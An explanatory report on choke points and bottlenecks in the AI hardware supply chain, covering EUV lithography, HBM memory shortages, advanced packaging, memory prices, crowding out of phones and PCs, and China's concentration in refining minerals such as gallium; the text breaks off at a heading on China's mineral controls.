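# Choke points in the growth of AI and robotics: how they fail, how to see trouble coming and how to manage them

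## What a choke point is, and the chain of inputs behind AI

Artificial intelligence runs on physical equipment. Training a model and using it to answer requests both take computing capacity, or compute. Compute comes from specialised chips, which depend on factories, machine tools, refined metals, buildings, electricity and a great deal of money spent in advance. Robots need all of these, plus motors, magnets and gears. How fast AI and robots spread therefore depends partly on how fast each of these supplies can grow, and on what happens when one of them fails.

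A bottleneck and a choke point are different things, though people often use the terms interchangeably. A bottleneck is the input that currently limits total output, so more of any other input would not increase output. In the autumn of 2026, memory chips were the bottleneck for many makers of AI servers. The American memory maker Micron told analysts that its customers were shipping some servers with less memory than they wanted, to spread a limited supply over as many processors as possible, according to *半導体メモリー大手マイクロン決算が映す｢終わりの見えないメモリー不足｣*, a report in the Japanese business publication Toyo Keizai.

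A choke point is an input that has few suppliers and no quick substitute, and whose loss would stop or sharply cut output. It may or may not limit output today. Gallium, a metal used in some chips, is an example. The economist Akimitsu (2026), writing in *Artificial Intelligence*, reports from US Geological Survey data that China produces about 99% of the world's primary low-purity gallium. In 2026 chip executives complained of shortages of memory, wafers and packaging, but not of gallium. If Chinese supply stopped, though, the chipmakers that use gallium would have few other places to buy it. The memory that AI chips need is a choke point that also limited output in 2026, because only three companies make it and they could not make enough.

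### The chain, link by link

The chain starts with mined and refined minerals, including silicon, gallium, tungsten, copper and rare earths. Chipmakers use specialised tools to turn purified silicon into chips. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the most complex of these tools, the EUV lithography machine, which uses extreme-ultraviolet light to print the finest chip patterns.

Chip factories, called fabs, use these tools to make two kinds of chip that AI needs. Logic chips do the arithmetic, and TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all of those used for AI. Memory chips hold the data. The most important kind for AI is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of memory chips that sit beside the logic chip and feed it data quickly. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make it. Advanced packaging joins logic and memory into one accelerator, a chip built for AI arithmetic, such as Nvidia's GPUs or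 Google's TPUs. TSMC's version of this step, CoWoS, dominates the market.

Operators fill data centres with racks of accelerators, along with networking and cooling equipment. The electricity comes from the grid or from behind-the-meter power, meaning generators or batteries on the customer's own site. A new power plant has to join an interconnection queue, the list of projects waiting for study and permission to connect to the grid. In the United States, a typical new generator now spends about five years in the queue, up from under two in 2008, according to figures Akimitsu cites.

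Companies have to pay for all of this long before it earns them any money. Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle planned almost $700 billion of capital spending for 2026, most of it for AI, according to *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS. In June the research group Epoch AI calculated that spending by the same five companies was on track to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter, according to its *AI data centers*.

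AI developers turn the compute into models. Some of the largest, including OpenAI and Anthropic, own very little hardware and rent it from cloud companies. Much of the compute a developer uses is experimental compute, which is used to test research ideas. According to Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, companies spend many times as much on experiments, dead ends and unreleased models as on final training runs.

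The last link consists of the organisations that use models and the robots that some models control. A model does little for output in a company that has not changed how it works, so this link can limit growth like any other. Robots also use the same chips as data centres. SK Hynix expects robots and self-driving cars to add to memory demand over the coming years, according to Root.cz's *Nedostatek pamětí může trvat až do roku 2030, říká výrobce SK Hynix*, a Czech report on the company's results.

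### The smallest input sets the pace

If inputs combine in fixed proportions, as in a recipe, the supply of each input can support only a certain amount of finished product. Output equals the smallest of those amounts.

Take a company that is assembling racks of AI servers. It has enough logic chips for 120 racks, packaging for 110, electricity for 90 and memory for 80:

output = min(120, 110, 90, 80) = 80 racks

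Memory is the bottleneck, so more logic chips, packaging or power would not raise output. Now suppose the company finds memory for another 20 racks, enough for 100 in total. Output rises by only 10, to 90 racks, because there is only enough power for 90. Half of the new memory sits idle, and the company should spend its next dollar on power.

The same rule in farm chemistry is Liebig's law of the minimum, which holds that the scarcest nutrient limits the crop. A teaching page from Stanford applies it to AI by setting the growth rate of usable compute equal to that of the slowest-growing input among chips, memory bandwidth, energy and networking. According to the page, the rule leaves out that the inputs depend on one another, since more chips need more energy, and that several inputs can each hold a real system back a little at the same time.

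In the example, logic chips for 40 racks sit in a warehouse until the extra memory arrives. Computing capacity or efficiency gains that build up unused like this are called a compute overhang. Because of this overhang, output can jump suddenly when the constraint lifts.

Bottlenecks therefore move, as they recently have in AI chip production. From late 2024 to early 2025, the tightest step was advanced packaging, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). TSMC expanded its packaging lines, and during 2025 the shortage moved to HBM. The supply of logic constrained production less, because the four largest American designers of AI chips took only about 11% of leading-edge logic wafers (the silicon discs from which manufacturers cut chips) and could get more by outbidding makers of phones and PCs.

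The main constraint on the build-out as a whole has shifted too. CNAS identifies power for data centres as the most common constraint in 2024 and 2025, and chips as the tightest one in 2026. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the bottleneck "goes back and forth. Right now, again, it's chips."

Companies face different bottlenecks, so any statement about *the* bottleneck is an average across them. In late 2025 Microsoft still named energy as its main concern, and a few months later OpenAI executives named chips. In November 2026 Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told analysts that demand still exceeded supply, and also described land, power and customers' access to capital as limits, according to IT Masters Mag's *Nvidia Q3 2027*. One shortage can also cause another. A company that expects to run short of power orders fewer chips, as CNAS points out. Chipmakers then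 have less reason to expand, so there are too few chips when the power arrives.

### Lead times and substitutes

How long a bottleneck lasts depends on lead time, the time from ordering something to having it in working use. Lead times vary widely along the chain. Epoch AI estimates that the fab makes an accelerator's logic chip about 16 weeks before the accelerator ships, and that packaging takes place about 8 weeks before. A new fab takes two to four years, sometimes longer. SK Hynix does not expect a $13 billion plant to open until 2030. Lead times for electricity also vary. xAI got a 140-megawatt data centre running in 122 days by using gas turbines, while a generator may spend five years in the grid queue.

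Until new capacity opens, extra spending mostly raises prices. According to Kiến Thức's *Cơn khát AI khiến giá RAM tăng phi mã*, a Vietnamese news report, revenue from DRAM, the standard working memory in computers, reached nearly $200 billion in the third quarter of 2026. That was almost five times as much as a year earlier, while the quantity sold rose by about 4%.

How much a shortage hurts also depends on the elasticity of substitution, or how easily one input can replace another. Economists measure it by how far producers shift from one input to the other when their relative price changes by 1%. In the rack example the elasticity is zero, because extra logic can't replace missing memory. When the elasticity is above one, producers can largely work around a shortage. When it is below one, the scarcer input increasingly limits output, even if producers add more of the other.

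Micron's customers show that the real figure for memory is low but not zero. A builder with memory for 80 full racks could assemble 90 racks with eight-ninths of the usual memory in each, and accept slower machines. Such substitution also hides part of the shortage. Toyo Keizai reported that Micron's president, Manish Bhatia, agreed with an analyst that new supply might go into restoring the specifications customers had cut. If so, production could rise a good deal before anyone saw a surplus.

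### Measuring concentration

The usual measure of how few suppliers a market has is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI). To calculate it, square each supplier's share of the market, add up the squares and multiply by 10,000:

HHI = 10,000 × (s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …)

A monopoly scores 10,000 on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, and four equal firms score 10,000 × 4 × 0.25² = 2,500. American competition agencies call a market highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800. TSMC has about 90% of advanced packaging, which contributes 10,000 × 0.9² = 8,100 points. Its rivals could add at most 100. Dividing 10,000 by a market's score gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce that score, which is about 1.2 for advanced packaging, compared with four in the equal-firm example.

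Akimitsu calculated the index along the whole chain and found that it rises towards the raw materials, from about 1,150 for the use of leading AI models to 9,804 for gallium. The gallium figure treats countries rather than companies as the suppliers, which can change the result a lot. The development of leading models scores around 500 by company but above 5,000 by country, because almost all the developers are American or Chinese.

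The HHI indicates exposure but is a poor guide to current shortages. Packaging scores almost twice as high as HBM, yet in 2026 the packaging shortage was easing while memory was severely short. The index is of little use for electricity, where the obstacle is the wait for equipment and permission.

### Five failure modes

A failure mode is a distinct way in which a choke point does harm. There are five to keep apart:

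- Slow-down: output keeps growing, but more slowly than buyers want, because one input cannot keep up.
- Sudden loss: the supply of an input stops or drops sharply, and production that needs it stops too.
- Crowding out: buyers with more money take the scarce input, and other users pay more or go without.
- Stranded investment: companies build capacity that then stands idle, for want of another input or of customers.
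- Use as leverage: a government or company that controls an input withholds it, or threatens to, in order to get something else.

One episode can pass through several of these. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, carmakers cancelled chip orders because they expected a slump, and chipmakers gave the capacity to other customers. When car sales recovered, carmakers could not get enough chips. Cars worth tens of thousands of dollars stood unfinished because they lacked parts that cost a few dollars, and CNAS cites an estimate that the industry lost $210 billion in 2021. Buyers then placed duplicate orders to be safe, and manufacturers who had expanded to fill those orders ended up with excess capacity and heavy losses. Partly because of this stranded investment, TSMC and the big memory makers invested less in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022, which is one reason chips were short in 2026.

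It could happen again. In November 2026, Altman warned that several chipmakers were planning their expansion around orders from the same few AI companies, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI chief cools chipmakers’ inflated expectations*.

Crowding out is already affecting consumer electronics. Kiến Thức reported that smartphone shipments fell by about 20% in the third quarter of 2026 and PC shipments fell from 78.5 million to 62.7 million as memory prices rose. Gallium is an example of leverage. China began requiring export licences for it in 2023 and banned sales to the United States in 2024, after which the price outside China rose sharply.

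### The size of the build-out

Epoch AI publishes the best public estimates of how much AI compute exists, based on company accounts, analysts' reports and news coverage. Its *AI Chip Sales* measures compute in H100-equivalents, which are a chip's peak rate of 8-bit arithmetic divided by that of Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Google's TPUv7 counts as about 2.3 H100s. Performance in use can differ from these peak ratings.

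By late 2025 the five largest chip designers had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). That number counts weak and powerful chips equally, so it is not a total in H100-equivalents. It also includes some chips that had been delivered but not yet installed and brought online. In December 2025 five leading developers (OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI) together used roughly six million H100-equivalents, according to the central estimates in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Epoch AI notes that much of the world's AI compute serves users outside the top laboratories. Running every chip that the major manufacturers had sold as of 2025 would take about 30 gigawatts, close to the peak demand of New York State. Epoch AI calculated that figure by multiplying the chips' rated power by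 2.5 to allow for servers, networking and cooling.

The total has grown a good deal since. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, shipments of Google's TPUs through its partner Broadcom reached two million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026 alone, double the previous quarter's figure.

The computing power of the chips sold each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023. Since 2024 it has grown about 2.5-fold a year, doubling every nine months. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

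Even the slower rate is hard to plan for. Performance per chip has improved by about 1.6 times a year since 2015, according to Epoch AI. If that continues, the number of chips has to grow by roughly another 1.6 times a year to keep up the nine-month doubling. Over the two to four years it takes to build a fab, that compounds to between two and a half and six times as many chips, and the manufacturer has to decide before construction starts how much of that demand to expect.

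## Making the chips: lithography, logic, packaging and memory

Several factories, often in different countries, help make each accelerator, and the scarcest part limits output, as in the rack example. Suppliers can expand some steps much faster than others.

### EUV lithography

A lithography machine projects a pattern onto a wafer coated with light-sensitive material. The fab etches the pattern into the wafer and repeats the process layer by layer until the chip is complete. EUV light has a much shorter wavelength than the light in older machines, so it can print finer lines. Makers of advanced logic and DRAM both use it.

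ASML's monopoly gives this step the maximum HHI of 10,000. The company shipped 44 of its standard EUV machines in 2025 and plans to make about 65 in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026). In July, ASML (2026) announced that it would add 30% to this capacity for 2027 and was looking into another 30% for 2028. That would mean about 85 machines in 2027 and 110 in 2028. By October, ASML no longer expected this expanded capacity to meet demand in either year, and some customers were asking about machines for 2030.

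The machines cost about $270 million each, judging by ASML's third-quarter sales. Each one runs for years, so a 30% rise in yearly shipments doesn't raise the world's chip output by 30%. A model due in early 2027 will process up to 260 wafers an hour, about 13% more than the current one. ASML also sells upgrades for machines already in use, which add capacity much sooner than a new machine or building would.

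Logic chipmakers such as TSMC and memory makers such as SK Hynix compete for the same machines, including ASML's EUV lithography machines. Memory makers bought 46% of ASML's equipment by value in the third quarter of 2026, and ASML expects its sales to them to grow by about 75% over the year.

### Logic wafers

Chipmakers call each generation of their manufacturing process a node and label it in nanometres, with smaller numbers for newer generations. The main accelerators of 2025 used nodes between 3 and 5 nanometres. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC has about 90% of the world's capacity at these nodes, which puts the HHI above 8,100, about as high as for advanced packaging. Fabs worldwide made roughly 3.2 to 3.5 million wafers at these nodes during the twelve months when they were making chips for the accelerators of 2025.

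After building a new fab and installing the EUV machines, the chipmaker has to raise its yield, the share of chips on each wafer that work. A higher yield means more working chips from the same wafers and equipment.

### HBM stacks

To make HBM, a memory company thins DRAM chips, or dies, until they are thinner than a sheet of paper and makes thousands of tiny holes through each one for vertical connections. It then stacks eight or twelve dies. Nvidia's B300 carries 288 gigabytes of this memory, more than double the 141 gigabytes on the older H200.

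With three suppliers, the HBM market can't have an HHI below 3,333, the score for three equal firms. SK Hynix has almost half the market, according to figures from the bank Nomura in Mediafax's *Cererea pentru cipurile AI este de două ori mai mare decât oferta* (2026), a Romanian news report. But the investment firm Bernstein estimated that Samsung's HBM revenue overtook SK Hynix's in the third quarter of 2026. The same companies dominate DRAM as a whole. Samsung took 37.8% of DRAM revenue in that quarter, SK Hynix 28.7% and Micron 20.6%, according to UDN's *TrendForce：北美CSP追加訂單驅動 第3季DRAM產業營收季增24.5%* (2026), a Taiwanese report on data from the market researcher TrendForce. These shares give an HHI of about 2,700.

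Micron says HBM takes three times as much wafer area as the same amount of DDR5, the current standard memory for PCs and servers, according to Blaze Media's *Smartphone and laptop prices are rising. Here's why they won't stop* (2026). *AI가 바꾼 공식…"메모리 공급난, 몇 분기로 안 끝난다* (박, 2026) reports that an executive at the research firm TechInsights told a seminar that HBM needs more area because its dies are larger and the maker also has to stack and test them.

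Stacking lowers the yield because one bad layer can ruin a whole stack. Suppose each layer has a 99% chance of surviving the process:

12 layers: 0.99¹² ≈ 89% of stacks work
8 layers: 0.99⁸ ≈ 92% of stacks work

If each layer had a 95% yield, only 54% of twelve-layer stacks would work, so a small improvement per layer adds a lot of supply. SK Hynix told analysts in October 2026 that yields of HBM4, the newest generation of high-bandwidth memory, had beaten its plan (권 and 박, 2026, *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청*).

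Through the three-to-one ratio, AI demand also affects the supply of memory for phones and laptops. Take a company with 100 wafers a week, each of which can hold three units of ordinary DRAM or one unit of HBM. With 20 wafers on HBM, it makes 20 units of HBM and 240 of ordinary DRAM. If it moves 10 more wafers to HBM, it makes 30 units of HBM and 210 of ordinary DRAM. HBM output rises by half, ordinary DRAM output falls by an eighth, and total output falls from 260 units to 240. Actual shifts are about this large. A Samsung executive expected HBM to make up nearly 30% of DRAM production in 2027, up from 20% in 2026, according to Engadget's *There is no end in sight for the GPU supply problem* (2026).

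### Packaging

In CoWoS packaging, TSMC places the logic die and the HBM stacks side by side on an interposer, a thin layer of silicon with dense, short wiring. Conventional packaging can't fit enough connections between the logic die and the memory.

TSMC doesn't publish its packaging capacity, so Epoch AI relies on outside estimates. These put it at 13,000 to 16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023, 35,000 to 40,000 a year later and 65,000 to 75,000 at the end of 2025. Capacity grew almost fivefold in two years, less time than many fabs take to build.

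Shortages of cheaper parts can also delay accelerator production. Fusion Worldwide, an electronics distributor, warns of tight supplies of substrates (the boards beneath the package) and of the special glass cloth inside them. Distributors profit when customers buy early, so the warning deserves some skepticism.

### How the shortage moved from packaging to memory

Epoch AI's component study, from May 2026, estimates how much of each input the four largest American designers of AI chips used: Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon. The calculation is simple in outline:

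share of supply = (chips made × amount of the input per chip) ÷ total supply of the input

Companies publish almost none of these numbers. Epoch AI estimates the number of chips by dividing revenue by average prices. It estimates the inputs per chip from die sizes, yields and memory capacity. For the supply of logic wafers, it divides TSMC's revenue from each node by an estimated wafer price and scales up to include TSMC's rivals. It measures HBM in dollars, using Micron's estimates of a market worth $18 billion in 2024 and $35 billion in 2025. Because chips are sold weeks after they are made, it matches the chips sold in 2025 to wafers made from about September 2024 to August 2025.

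To account for uncertainty, Epoch AI repeats the calculation many times with values drawn at random from a plausible range for each input, then reports the median and a 90% interval. This can't correct for wrong ranges. Epoch AI also thinks its figures for Google and Amazon are somewhat low, because it can't see the parts they hold in stock.

In late 2024 and early 2025, the four designers took nearly all of TSMC's CoWoS output. Their share then fell to 80–85% as TSMC expanded. Their share of HBM jumped in early 2025, and by the second half of the year they were taking nearly all of it.

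The jump in the HBM share is weaker evidence of a shortage than it looks, because new American export controls shut out Chinese buyers at the end of 2024. The remaining buyers' share would have risen even if their orders had stayed the same, though their orders also grew fast because newer accelerators carry more memory. There is better evidence in reports, cited by Epoch AI, that large customers offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines, including the EUV machines.

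The four designers' spending on components rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and HBM accounted for about $20 billion of the increase. Memory made up 52% of component costs in early 2024 and 63% in late 2025, while packaging fell from 19% to 15% and logic stayed near 13%. Memory's share very probably did grow, even allowing for errors in the cost estimates. If only the cost of memory is uncertain, the range for its share moves from 48–56% to 60–67%. The ranges would overlap if every cost estimate were wrong in the least favourable direction, but that combination of errors is unlikely.

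### Why logic was easier to get, and why that is changing

The four designers used only about 11% of advanced logic wafers, so they could take many more without depriving other buyers of much. If they had taken 50% more while total supply stayed the same, their share would have risen from 11% to 16.5%, and everyone else would have lost about 6% of their wafers.

Outbidding the other buyers was also cheap. Logic is about 13% of an accelerator's component cost, so paying 50% more for it raises the total by only about 6.5%. By contrast, AI companies already bought nearly all the HBM, so they could only bid against each other until memory makers converted more production lines to it.

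This advantage shrinks as AI grows. If total supply stayed fixed, doubling AI's share from 11% to 22% would take 12% of the other buyers' wafers. Doubling it again, to 44%, would take 28% of what they had left. Supply does grow, but Epoch AI expects advanced logic to become a more serious bottleneck over the next few years, partly because Nvidia's new Rubin chips move to the 3-nanometre node.

AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, told reporters in Taipei in October 2026 that the company needed more advanced wafers and now planned supply with its partners three to five years ahead, up from one or two. She also described memory as tight across the industry. This account comes from *The Chip Shortage Just Got a 2027 Date Stamp* (2026) in Money Morning, an investor newsletter that is bullish on chip shares.

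### Memory prices

Memory is sold at spot prices for immediate purchases and at contract prices for the larger volumes that manufacturers and their customers negotiate in advance. The spot price of DRAM per bit began to rise sharply in May 2025, according to TechInsights' *The Chip Insider*. JP Morgan expects DRAM prices at the end of 2026 to be five times their 2024 level, Engadget reports. This fits the almost fivefold rise in DRAM revenue.

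The steepest rises in memory prices may be over. Average DRAM prices rose 47% in the second quarter of 2026, according to the market research firm IDC. SK Hynix's average DRAM price rose by a percentage in the high twenties in the third quarter, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *SK hynix says DRAM, HBM booked through 2029* (2026). For the fourth quarter, TrendForce forecast that contract prices would rise 10–15% for conventional DRAM and 15–20% for NAND flash, which keeps data when the power is off, according to Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026).

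TrendForce forecasts that DRAM prices will rise by 5–10% in the first quarter of 2027, 3–8% in the second and 0–5% in each of the last two, according to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026). Price growth would slow, but the compounded increases would still leave prices 8–31% higher at the end of 2027 than at the end of 2026.

Ordinary DRAM has become so expensive that HBM may no longer be the most profitable use of a wafer. Engadget reports that HBM is priced about 30% above traditional DRAM. If this is a price per bit, and a wafer yields a third as many bits when used for HBM, it earns 1.3 ÷ 3, or about 43%, of what it would earn as ordinary DRAM. One likely reason for the gap is that companies set HBM prices a year ahead, so those prices lag when the market rises quickly. SK Hynix expects its 2027 HBM prices to narrow the gap.

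Phone and PC makers don't gain much from this, because AI data centres need ordinary DRAM too. In the fourth quarter of 2026, memory manufacturers were still moving production from phones and PCs to servers, according to TrendForce research in UDN's *集邦：AI Server增量需求支撐第4季記憶體合約價漲勢 DRAM季增10-15%* (2026). CSIS, another Washington think tank, reports in *AI Has a Memory Problem* that data centres will use roughly 70% of the world's memory output in 2026.

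High memory prices also squeeze AI companies' other spending. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar; DRAM and NAND Flash to Account for 68%* (2026) estimates that memory will take 47% of the large cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027, while total spending grows by 98% and then 50%. If their spending in 2025 was 100, then:

2026: 198 in total, of which 93 goes on memory and 105 on everything else
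2027: 297 in total, of which 202 goes on memory and 95 on everything else

On these figures, the whole increase in 2027 goes to memory, and spending on processors, buildings and power equipment falls by about 9%. The forecast is extreme, and a modest change in memory prices would alter it a lot. But it shows that a large rise in spending can add little computing capacity when one input is scarce.

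### Contracts that lock up capacity

Memory companies used to sell much of their output at short notice and at market prices, but they now sign long-term agreements with their largest customers. SK hynix (2026) has signed agreements with 14 customers. These typically last five years, and together they cover more than half of its production capacity for 2027 and 2028. The company told analysts that, counting deals still under negotiation, its DRAM and HBM were effectively sold out through 2029.

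Samsung is moving 60–70% of its capacity into binding multi-year agreements, as Chen reported in *Samsung* (2026). Micron's customers have committed to buy $100 billion of memory under 16 agreements with minimum prices and cash deposits, according to Blaze Media. Some cloud companies have secured supplies into 2030 and 2031, according to ChannelNews' *Smartphone Prices Could Jump 30% In 2027 As AI Fuels Memory Shortage* (2026).

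Many agreements set a price range instead of a fixed price. TrendForce estimates that price ceilings in long-term agreements cover nearly half of DRAM purchases, which is one reason it expects prices to rise more slowly. The ceilings protect only the companies that signed, so when demand rises further, the other buyers have to compete for the uncommitted supply and their prices can rise much more. A laptop maker without a contract therefore carries more of the risk than a cloud company with one.

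Some AI companies are stretching their memory supply by switching from stacks of twelve HBM dies to stacks of eight, according to 董 (2026), in *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会*, a Chinese report on SK Hynix's call with analysts. This lets them build more accelerators from the same number of dies. Each accelerator gets less memory, although newer, higher-capacity dies make up for much of the loss.

### Phones and PCs

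Consumer electronics show how much crowding out this has caused. Mediasat's *IDC* (2026) summarises the forecasts IDC published on 2 December 2026. The 2025 figures for phone prices and PCs in this table are calculated from IDC's growth rates.

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phones shipped | 1.27 billion | 1.09 billion | 953 million |
| Average phone price | about $455 | $586 | $682 |
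| PCs shipped | about 296 million | 255 million | 227 million |

The industry last shipped fewer than a billion phones in 2012, and 2027 would be the worst year for PCs since 2005. Over the two years, people would buy about half a billion fewer phones than if shipments had stayed at their 2025 level. IDC names the memory shortage as the main cause, but its forecast doesn't estimate what shipments would be without AI demand, so some of the fall may have other causes.

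Nearly all of the loss is in cheap phones. IDC expects shipments of phones under $200 to fall from 533 million in 2025 to about 180 million in 2027. Subtracting these from the totals leaves 737 million more expensive phones in 2025 and 773 million in 2027, a rise of about 5%. Part of that rise comes from models that used to cost just under $200 and now cost more. Total shipments fall by a quarter over the two years, but IDC expects phone revenue to grow slightly in 2027.

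Memory makes up a larger share of the cost of a cheap phone than of an expensive one, and people who buy cheap phones are less able to pay more. The fall in shipments therefore varies by region and type of phone. For 2027, IDC forecasts a drop of 20.1% in the Middle East and Africa and 3% in the United States, according to Bez Kabli's *IDC cuts 2027 forecast for sub-$200 phones by 105 million* (2026). IDC expects iPhone shipments to fall by 2.8% and Android shipments by 15.8%.

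The size of the effect is still uncertain. Counterpoint Research, another market research firm, expects phone shipments to fall by 6% in 2027, about half of IDC's 12.6%. In August, IDC's *Smartphone Shipments Set for Record 16.7% Drop in 2026* (Popal, Jeronimo and Reith, 2026) forecast a steeper fall for 2026 than IDC does now, but IDC has since raised its forecast of the 2027 price increase from about 7% to 16.5%. Shipment figures also don't capture all of the harm, because manufacturers have cut the memory in some models, so a buyer may pay the usual price for a worse phone.

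### Shortage until 2030, or a glut

SK Hynix expects demand for memory to exceed supply through 2030 because the newest processes are difficult and new plants take a long time to build. Chey Tae-won, chairman of its parent company, SK Group, has said that production will stay about 20% below demand until at least 2030, according to Engadget. Both have an interest in this forecast, since customers who fear a shortage sign longer contracts at higher prices. IDC, which doesn't sell memory, expects some relief in the second half of 2028, but thinks manufacturers will serve AI and server customers first even then.

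Plans for new plants suggest the memory shortage will be long. A memory fab costs $15–20 billion, according to CSIS. Micron expects the first wafers from one Idaho fab in mid-2027, from another in late 2028 and from a New York fab after 2030. SK Hynix warns that building more fabs won't increase memory output proportionally, because HBM takes more resources to make and each new process generation adds fewer bits per wafer than earlier ones did.

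The opposite risk is a glut. Howell (2026), in *Beyond the Memory Cycle*, a CSIS analysis from September, warns that the current expansion could lead to overcapacity. The memory industry has a long history of gluts. When prices are high, manufacturers all build at about the same time, and the new plants open together a few years later. By then most of the cost is sunk, so each company keeps producing as long as the price covers its running costs, and prices collapse. The industry had 31 weeks of memory in stock in early 2023, according to TechInsights, but two years later it was heading into a severe shortage.

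Counterpoint Research expects DRAM capacity to grow by 50% between 2026 and 2028, with plants opening more than six months sooner than it had previously thought. A rough calculation shows what it would take for this to end the shortage. Using Chey's figure, set demand in 2026 at 100 and supply at 80:

supply in 2028: 80 × 1.5 = 120
demand in 2028, growing 25% a year: 100 × 1.25² ≈ 156
demand in 2028, growing 10% a year: 100 × 1.10² = 121

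SK Hynix expects DRAM demand to grow by a percentage in the mid-twenties in 2027. At that rate the shortage would get worse. If growth slowed to about 10% a year, supply would catch up in 2028, and any slower growth would produce a surplus. This could happen without a collapse in AI spending. The calculation treats capacity as equal to output, which overstates supply if more capacity goes to HBM. It also leaves out the phone and PC buyers that lower prices would bring back.

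Current orders may exaggerate demand. SK Hynix says that customers want more than twice as much HBM as it can supply, but some of their orders may be duplicates, as in the pandemic chip shortage. Counterpoint warns of double ordering for servers too. Chinese companies could add to any surplus of ordinary memory. CXMT, the largest Chinese DRAM maker, already has about 30% of its home market and is expanding quickly, mostly in standard DRAM. The extra supply would help makers of cheap phones well before it helped makers of accelerators.

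Investors take the risk seriously. In late October, SK Hynix's shares were down by just over half from their mid-year peak, even though the company had just reported an operating margin of 80% (Ganglani, *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*, 2026). The Bank of Korea estimated that South Korean exports could fall as much as $100 billion short of earlier forecasts if large American technology companies cut their AI spending.

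The memory cycle may be milder than before. TechInsights' *The Chip Insider® AI semiconductors HBM Memory market* argues that memory is becoming less cyclical because most HBM isn't a commodity that buyers can easily get elsewhere. Long contracts with deposits and minimum prices also protect manufacturers from a moderate fall in demand. They offer less protection if AI companies run short of money at the same time, since a few of these companies and their cloud providers account for much of the demand.

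SK Hynix is speeding up work on the shells of its new fabs, but to hedge against a glut it will open the clean rooms, where production takes place, in stages and install equipment as demand requires. This lets it leave part of a fab empty at fairly low cost if demand slows, but a finished shell won't add to memory output until the company has ordered and installed the machines.

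## Sudden loss of supply: Taiwan, export controls and refined minerals

The memory shortage built up over many months, and companies willing to pay enough could still get chips. A war, an export ban or a strike on a gas plant can cut off an input within days. Some of the inputs most exposed to such a loss cost chipmakers very little.

### Cheap inputs that chipmakers can't do without

The effect of a price rise depends on the input's cost share, meaning the share of a product's cost that goes on that input:

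percentage rise in the product's cost = cost share × percentage rise in the input's price

The formula holds for small changes but gives an upper limit for large ones, because producers may find ways to use less of the expensive input.

Akimitsu calls gallium's share of a chip's cost negligible, without putting a number on it. Suppose a $1,000 chip contains $1 of gallium, a cost share of 0.1%:

gallium price doubles: 0.1% × 100% = 0.1%, or $1 per chip
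gallium price rises tenfold: 0.1% × 900% = 0.9%, or $9 per chip

By contrast, memory made up 63% of accelerator component costs in late 2025, so a doubling of its price could raise those costs by 63%.

If gallium runs out, the formula no longer helps. The recipe is fixed, so the maker can't produce chips without gallium. It loses $1,000 of sales for lack of $1 of metal, and offering ten times the price doesn't help if nobody has any to sell. Akimitsu concludes that losing access to the minerals in AI hardware threatens production, but their price hardly does.

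A real cutoff would be less abrupt, since manufacturers and traders hold some stock. It would also affect only some chips. Gallium is used in chips for power electronics and radio equipment, and germanium in infrared optics and optical fibre, according to Tom's Hardware's *China suspends ban on rare earth exports to the U.S* (2025). Losing them would probably affect a data centre's power supplies and networking before its accelerators.

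Losing the supply of process gases can stop a fab much faster. In the third quarter of 2025, a power cut at a gas supplier halted TSMC's Arizona plant for a few hours. TSMC had to scrap several thousand wafers, and the plant's quarterly profit fell by 99%, according to industry reports collected in MForum.ru's *TSMC планирует построить 12 фабов в Аризоне* (2026).

### From the mine to the refinery

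China's hold on many minerals is mostly not an accident of geology. Akimitsu calculated the HHI, a measure of concentration, by country at three stages: reserves (ore that companies can extract profitably at current prices), mining and refining.

| Mineral | Reserves | Mining | Refining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copper | 745 | 1,206 | 2,584 |
| Graphite | 1,833 | 6,114 | 8,649 |
| Cobalt | 2,815 | 5,562 | 6,241 |
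| Rare earths | 3,394 | 5,054 | 8,100 |

Mineral supply becomes more concentrated at each step from reserves to mining to refining. China has 1.3% of the world's cobalt reserves but refines 79% of its cobalt. Brazil has about a quarter of all rare-earth reserves but mines almost none of them. Akimitsu argues that companies and governments created this concentration, so other countries could build alternatives. Cobalt is a partial exception because half of the world's reserves are in the Democratic Republic of the Congo.

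Gallium has no ore of its own, but refineries can recover it as a by-product of making alumina, the raw material for aluminium. Western plants refine about a third of the world's alumina but recover almost no gallium. Akimitsu cites an assessment that existing bauxite and zinc processing could yield five times current gallium production if plants installed recovery equipment.

Low Chinese prices have discouraged gallium production elsewhere. Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan each stopped producing it when they couldn't match those prices, and a new producer has to worry that Chinese refiners will undercut it until it fails. Where a country also needs a new mine, getting from discovery to first production can take a decade or more.

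The mining figures behind these scores come from official American statistics, while most of the refining figures come from industry bodies and are a year older. These differences can't explain the wide gaps between mining and refining for graphite and rare earths, but they make the smaller gap for cobalt less certain. Akimitsu's figures for chips are weaker because they come largely from market-research firms, whose estimates are unaudited and change from quarter to quarter. For example, the HBM score of 4,174 is based on SK Hynix having about 57% of the market, but its share is just under half in Nomura's more recent figures.

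### China's mineral controls

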